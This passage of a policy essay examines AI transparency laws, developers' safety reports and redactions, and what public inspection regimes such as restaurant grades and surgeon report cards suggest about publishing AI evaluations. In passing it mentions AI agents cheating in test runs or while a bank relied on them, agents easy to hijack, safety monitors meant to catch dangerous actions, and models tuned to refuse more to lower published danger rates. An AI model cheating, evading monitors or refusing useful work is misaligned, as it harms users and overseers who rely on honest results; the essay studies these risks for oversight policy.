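Building an agent on somebody else's model doesn't normally make a team a frontier developer. Training a huge open-weight model a little further is a harder case, because the state laws count the original training towards a model's total, so the modified model could pass the 10²⁶ threshold. But California and New York cover only people who used, or intended to use, that much computing power themselves. Illinois's wording is slightly less clear. Under European Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the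 modification uses more than a third of the original computing power.

AB 1405 is the law most likely to affect academics. From 2029, a university team hired by a developer to check the developer's compliance with SB 53 would probably have to register as an auditor, but a team testing the same developer's model for a research paper wouldn't. If a team builds an unusually capable hacking agent with a public grant, these laws let the team and its funder decide whether to publish.

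### What developers promised

Before these laws took effect, the public depended on developers' promises. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they carried them out. They could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. They were still supposed to share the details with trusted bodies, such as their home governments. The agreement is stricter than SB 53 in one respect, because the state law lets a developer protect a trade secret without weighing the public benefit of disclosing it.

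Companies disagreed with their critics about which releases their disclosure commitments covered. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied, according to *Time*, that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model.

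SB 53 removes much of this discretion. If a model's training used enough computing power, the company must publish the report no later than it releases the model, even if it calls the release experimental. But outsiders often don't know how much computing power a company used, so they may not be able to tell whether the law applies.

### Do the documents support the conclusions?

In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. One practice they looked for was sharing evaluation results. The companies' overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks for each criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could close many of their gaps by copying competitors.

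These percentages measure written promises, which can differ a lot from what companies do. A company might publish detailed results without having promised to, or promise a great deal and test badly. Some developers also disclose more than the law requires. For example, some 2026 system cards list AISI's findings, while SB 53 requires developers to disclose only the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

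Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, made a more serious criticism in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He argued that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic rarely explained why the results meant the models were safe. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or beat human experts on several biology tests, yet OpenAI concluded that it fell just short of the level that would require stronger safeguards. Google published multiple-choice scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison. Stein-Perlman also thought the companies did too little to draw out the models' full capabilities during testing, and revealed too little about these efforts for outsiders to judge how much this mattered.

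The problem he described persists. In 2026, METR made much the same complaint about Anthropic's report on automated research. In June 2026, Anthropic stated in its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, since a model might help with known weapons without helping anyone invent a new one. But the second depends entirely on where Anthropic sets that threshold and how it tests for it. The STREAM checklist is useful because it prompts developers to explain both.

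Developers have partly answered the criticism by no longer trying to prove that some models are harmless. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it took the precaution of treating the model as highly capable at hacking. This is a good response to uncertain tests, because a company that assumes a model is dangerous doesn't need to rely on a low score. The company must then give readers evidence that its safeguards work.

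The same release led to one of the first disputes over compliance with SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by failing to apply extra safeguards that its own framework required for such a model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It said it was confident it had complied, according to *Fortune*. Outsiders could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published both the framework and its assessment of the model. Because the law mostly holds developers to rules they wrote themselves, an unclear promise can protect a company. Developers can also change those rules, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

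### Who checks what a developer redacts?

Developers have good reasons to redact trade secrets and details that would help someone get around their safeguards. California's legislators made incident reports confidential for security reasons, finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident.

Redactions can remove the evidence that a safety claim depends on. If a company says its monitor catches 99% of dangerous actions but redacts how it measured this, readers can't tell whether it tested the monitor against skilled attackers for a month or against 100 obvious attacks in an afternoon. Publishing the full method might help attackers, but readers can learn very little from the figure without it. Trade secrets are an especially broad ground for redaction. California's legal definition covers information that is valuable because others don't know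 it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, which could include prompts, training methods and perhaps even a list of failed experiments.

All three state transparency laws try to limit this. A developer may redact information only when necessary for a permitted reason, and avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted reason. The developer must also keep the original for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why. If the company in the example wrote that it had removed its test method to protect cybersecurity, readers would know what was missing but couldn't tell whether that was the real reason.

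The unredacted original is useful only if someone reads it. The attorneys general of California and Illinois can sue over a document that breaks the rules, but they first need to suspect that something is wrong. Neither state requires an official to approve redactions in advance. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million in either state, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The EU's approach is stronger because developers who follow the code must give the AI Office their frameworks and model reports without the redactions they make for the public, so European officials can check claims that Californian officials may see only in redacted form.

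From 2028, yearly audits in Illinois will include a check on whether developers follow the state's redaction rules, and auditors will have a right to the unredacted documents. An auditor should therefore compare the published versions with the originals and report any important redaction that wasn't necessary. The developer could redact parts of that criticism before publishing it, but only by claiming that they contain something the law protects, and the next year's auditor could check that claim.

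## Does publishing inspection results change what the inspected do?

From 2028, large AI developers in Illinois will have to publish redacted copies of their yearly audits. The assumption behind such laws is that developers will behave better if outsiders can see the results. There is little direct evidence about this for AI, and the best of it concerns face-analysis software. Researchers have measured the effects of published inspections much more thoroughly for restaurants, water utilities and heart surgeons.

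### AI companies named in an audit

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, a test of commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They used pictures of members of parliament from six countries and named the companies whose products they tested: IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

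Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test to see how the companies had responded to the first audit. All three had released new versions within seven months of that audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The repeat test also included Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Their error rates for darker-skinned women were 31% and 23%.

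This suggests that naming the companies led them to improve. The comparison is weak because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, so they may have improved too. The named companies might also have been planning updates already. But their largest improvements were for the group that the audit had singled out, which would be a surprising coincidence if the audit had no effect.

The improvement may also have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) tested face software on several tasks and found that Amazon's and Microsoft's products performed most equally across groups when guessing sex, the task on which auditors had publicly criticised them. Large gaps between groups remained on other tasks. If developers of language models respond similarly, a published test of one kind of cheating might lead them to fix that kind and leave the rest.

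The facial analysis companies also had an easy choice, because fixing mistakes made their products better. Removing a model's hacking ability, by contrast, may make it worse at repairing software, which customers pay for. Companies' willingness to fix embarrassing defects is therefore weak evidence that they would give up a dangerous ability that helps sell their product.

Publicly scoring AI developers on openness has had mixed results. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives developers a yearly score out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that it then fell to 40. Part of the fall may be due to new questions and newly added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Brundage and colleagues note that, by some analyses, reporting on outside audits has also got worse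 over time. At the least, yearly scores haven't been enough to keep disclosure improving.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began giving every restaurant it inspected a card showing its result: A for a score of 90 or more, B for 80 to 89, C for 70 to 79, and the score itself for anything lower. Some cities within the county made restaurants display the card at once, while others made display optional for some months.

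The county had inspected restaurants for years before it made them display grade cards, so economists could compare results before and after the change. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used inspection scores and tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't change when its hygiene score did. Once display was compulsory, A-grade restaurants earned 5.7% more than before, B-grade restaurants 0.7% more and C-grade restaurants about 1% less. Allowing for changes in how inspectors marked, hygiene scores rose by 5.3%.

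Jin and Leslie used hospital records to argue that scores had not risen only because inspectors became more generous once a bad grade could hurt a business. The records showed 20% fewer admissions for foodborne illness. Nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the debates that later researchers traced.

The finding has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used hospital records from 1983 to 2009, while the original study had used five years of data. They showed that a large salmonella outbreak, probably caused by contaminated eggs from one ranch, had hit Southern California shortly before grading began. Cases were already falling when the county issued its first grade card, and they fell just as fast in neighbouring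 Orange County, which has not graded restaurants in modern times.

| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, as if they had introduced grades in 1998. This produced almost the same apparent benefit, although none of those counties had changed its policy. In a published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions in Los Angeles fell compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved restaurants in nearby counties too. This is possible,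 but it is hard to see why a Los Angeles policy would, in its first year, make cases fall twice as fast in Orange County as in Los Angeles.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results for revenue and hygiene scores, so customers probably did respond to the cards. But without the hospital result, there is much less reason to believe that kitchens became cleaner, because lenient inspectors could explain some or all of the rise in scores. Lenience was a problem elsewhere. In *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, Ho reported that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and that a good score in New York did little to predict how clean a restaurant would be at its next inspection.

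The cards influenced customers because the grade was simple, people saw it while deciding where to eat, and they could easily eat elsewhere. AI evaluations only partly meet these conditions. A business can often switch models easily, but it will struggle to interpret a score that depends heavily on the scaffold, as in the office-network example.

Diners also avoid dirty kitchens because they would be the ones to fall ill. If a model is unusually good at hacking, the victims will mostly be other people, and some customers will want the model more. Results about a model's reliability work more like hygiene grades because they concern dangers to the buyer. CAISI, for example, found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were easy to hijack.

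*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits, draws on restaurant grading. It warns about inflated and inconsistent grades, but still recommends a register with a summary of every audit, open either to everyone or to vetted people. A register would bypass confidentiality agreements and a company's right to review a report before publication.

### Drinking water: an effect without customers

Reports to customers about their tap water seem to have reduced violations, even though customers usually can't choose another supplier. A 1996 American law required local water utilities to tell their customers every year about any breach of the drinking-water standards. The first reports covered 1998. Utilities with up to 500 customers only had to provide the report on request, those with up to 9,999 had to publish it in a newspaper, and larger ones had to mail it to every customer.

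*The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) followed 517 utilities in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The larger ones, which had to mail out their reports, cut their total violations by 30% to 44%. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the study found that severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) found a similar result nationally in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* They matched utilities with similar ones that faced weaker disclosure rules and compared how their records changed. Disclosure cut health-related violations by about a third, and the effect lasted at least four years. Whether a utility disclosed its results in a newspaper or by post made little clear difference.

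Baker and colleagues found no sign that utilities reduced one danger by increasing another. Chlorine kills bacteria but can leave behind chemicals that may cause cancer, so a utility worried about bad publicity could have used too much of it. An AI developer could make a similar trade by training a model to refuse more requests, which would lower its published rate of dangerous answers but make it less useful to doctors and security researchers. A report that includes both the refusal rate and the rate of dangerous answers would reveal this trade.

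They couldn't rule out another trick, diluting bad results with extra samples, which earlier research had found in Massachusetts. Under the rules then in force, a large utility broke the standard for one group of bacteria if more than 5% of a month's samples tested positive. Three positive samples out of 50 make 6%, a violation. If the utility takes 15 more samples from clean taps that month, it has three out of 65, or 4.6%, and no violation. A developer whose agent cheats in 6% of runs could lower that rate the same way, by adding easy tasks to the test. Fixing the tasks and the number of runs in advance prevents this.

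It isn't clear why the reports worked. Baker and colleagues think pressure from customers was probably not the reason. The utilities had local monopolies, half were publicly owned, and the effect was no larger in places with richer customers or particular politics. They think it more likely that utilities learned something about their own performance by preparing the reports. But utilities already had to test their water and report violations to the government, so they had most of the information. Managers may have paid more attention to it once they had to sign a report to their neighbours.

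The water studies don't establish whether utilities improved because they learned from the data or because they dreaded writing the letter. If they learned from the data, an AI developer might improve just as much after a private evaluation, but if they dreaded the letter, private evaluations would lose most of the benefit. Anthropic changed an early version of Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had privately advised it not to release, so private findings can accompany real changes.

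AI evaluation lacks the common standard that contaminant reports had. The government set a legal limit for each contaminant, so a violation meant the same thing in every town. Most AI developers set their own danger thresholds and choose many of their own tests. A developer that must report every time a model crosses a threshold can reduce the number of reports by raising the threshold, without making its models any less dangerous.

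### Heart surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

Publication can also make things worse. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart-bypass patients in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states also published figures for individual surgeons. They adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons know things about a patient's health that the data don't include.

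Suppose a surgeon has 80 fairly healthy patients, each with a 2% risk of dying, and 20 very sick ones, each with a 15% risk. On average, 4.6 of the 100 will die. If he turns away 15 of the sick patients and the state's risk adjustment misses this, his death rate falls to 2.8%. But if those 15 patients each face a 25% risk without surgery, an average of 6.1 of the original 100 will die.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this behaviour in the records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. They followed everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not the person had an operation, because surgeons can choose whom to operate on but have little control over who has a heart attack.

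After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states were healthier before their operations than trends elsewhere would predict, by about 4% to 5% as measured by earlier hospital use, but heart attack patients as a whole were not. More people got bypasses, and all the additional operations went to healthier patients. Deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point among bypass patients, so the policy would have looked successful if only they had been studied.

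The sicker heart attack patients did much worse. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks also rose. Dranove and colleagues found one benefit, that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, but concluded that the report cards did more harm than good in the short run. Their data cover at most the first four years, so they couldn't tell whether hospitals later improved enough to make up for the harm.

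In a survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier patients. This supports the explanation, though other researchers who studied New York credited the cards with improving care.

Report cards failed because the people being graded could choose what counted towards their grade. AI developers have at least as much control, since they usually decide what an evaluator can test. If regulators published how often each company's agents fail at work, a company could improve its figure by blocking its agents from difficult jobs, even if customers then used something worse for those jobs.

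The solution is to measure a group that the inspected party can't choose, as Dranove and colleagues did. For AI, that means testing every model above a set size on tasks that the evaluator selects, and counting the tasks a developer excluded. Testing closed models this way would require the developer's cooperation or a law.

Phillip Leslie gave a similar warning about extending his restaurant results to health insurance. He thought insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were poor, and that customers differ in what they want from an insurer (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). Customers also differ in what they want from an AI model, so a single letter grade would probably serve them badly.

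### Criticism that stays private for a year

Some inspectors use publication as a threat. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least every three years.

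Each inspection report has two parts. The public part describes faults in particular audits without naming the clients. The private part criticises the firm's quality controls, such as how it supervises and trains its staff. If the firm satisfies the board within 12 months that it has dealt with a criticism, that criticism stays private. Otherwise, the board publishes it.

The board does carry out its threat to publish, but slowly. In October 2011 it published criticisms from its 2007 inspection of Deloitte, the first time it had done this to one of the four largest audit firms. Clients seem to care about such reports. The accounting researcher Albert Nagy reported in 2014 that audit firms lost market share after the board published criticisms of their quality controls.

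The threat of publication can give a firm a financial reason to fix a problem. If the fix costs $5 million and publication would cost the firm $20 million in lost business, the firm saves money on average by fixing the problem whenever the chance of publication is above 25%. If the inspector has no right to publish, that chance is zero, and the firm will fix the problem only for other reasons.

It is difficult to measure how well the arrangement works, because outsiders see only the criticisms that firms failed to deal with. Firms can also corrupt the inspections. KPMG, another of the four largest firms, obtained confidential lists of which of its audits the board planned to inspect, and staff improved the paperwork for some of them. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A developer gains a similar advantage if it trains its model on an evaluator's hidden tasks.

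The arrangement depends on an inspector that can return, judge whether the firm has fixed the problem, and publish without the firm's consent. Few outside evaluators of AI have all three powers. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator's contract could create the threat of publication by setting a date after which the evaluator may publish any criticism that a second test shows is still valid.

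Twelve months would be too long for most AI models, since a developer may have replaced the model by then. A much shorter period would suit weaknesses in a company's monitoring, which it can often repair quickly. The method is also better suited to faults a developer can fix than to facts customers need. If a model can help a novice make a weapon, or an agent cheated for months while a bank relied on it, people have reason to know even after the developer has fixed the problem.

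### Private ratings beside a public regulator

The American nuclear industry uses private and public inspection together. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and rate it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO shares the rating with the plant's owner but does not publish it.

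The ratings still have consequences. INPO has traditionally shared them among chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly rated company faces his peers. The industry's insurer has also considered them when setting premiums. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because each company knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. Secrecy made it easier for engineers to be frank with inspectors from other companies.

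Peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the company had not solved its problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's criticism then became much harder to ignore. It gave the company a harsh assessment of its management, and the company's top executives left in 1988.

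The NRC publishes most of its own findings but withholds many details about security against attackers. It gives each finding a colour, from green for very low safety significance to red for high, and inspects a plant more often as its record gets worse. Someone who lives near a plant can therefore learn how the NRC judges its safety, even though INPO's rating is secret.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations voluntarily gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its reports on safety incidents, and a campaign group requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the commission withhold them, partly because companies might stop volunteering such information if the government released it. AI developers that lend unreleased models to government testers can make the same argument.

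American reactors became much more reliable after INPO began its work. They produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. Not all of the improvement can be credited to INPO, because regulation also became stricter after the accident and changes in electricity markets later gave owners more reason to keep their plants running.

AI companies share some of the nuclear industry's motives, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them. But most nuclear companies in the 1980s sold electricity in separate areas and lost little by helping each other. AI companies compete for the same customers, so a visiting engineer from a rival might learn things worth billions of dollars. Staff from an independent evaluator would be safer.

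The larger difference is that nuclear plants also have a government regulator. INPO could keep its ratings secret without leaving the public ignorant because the NRC inspected the same plants, could close them and published what it found. The US government's AI testing centre has mostly stopped publishing assessments and can't order a developer to fix a fault. The EU is closer to the nuclear arrangement, since its AI Office receives developers' full reports and can enforce the AI Act, but the office isn't required to publish its own assessment of each model.
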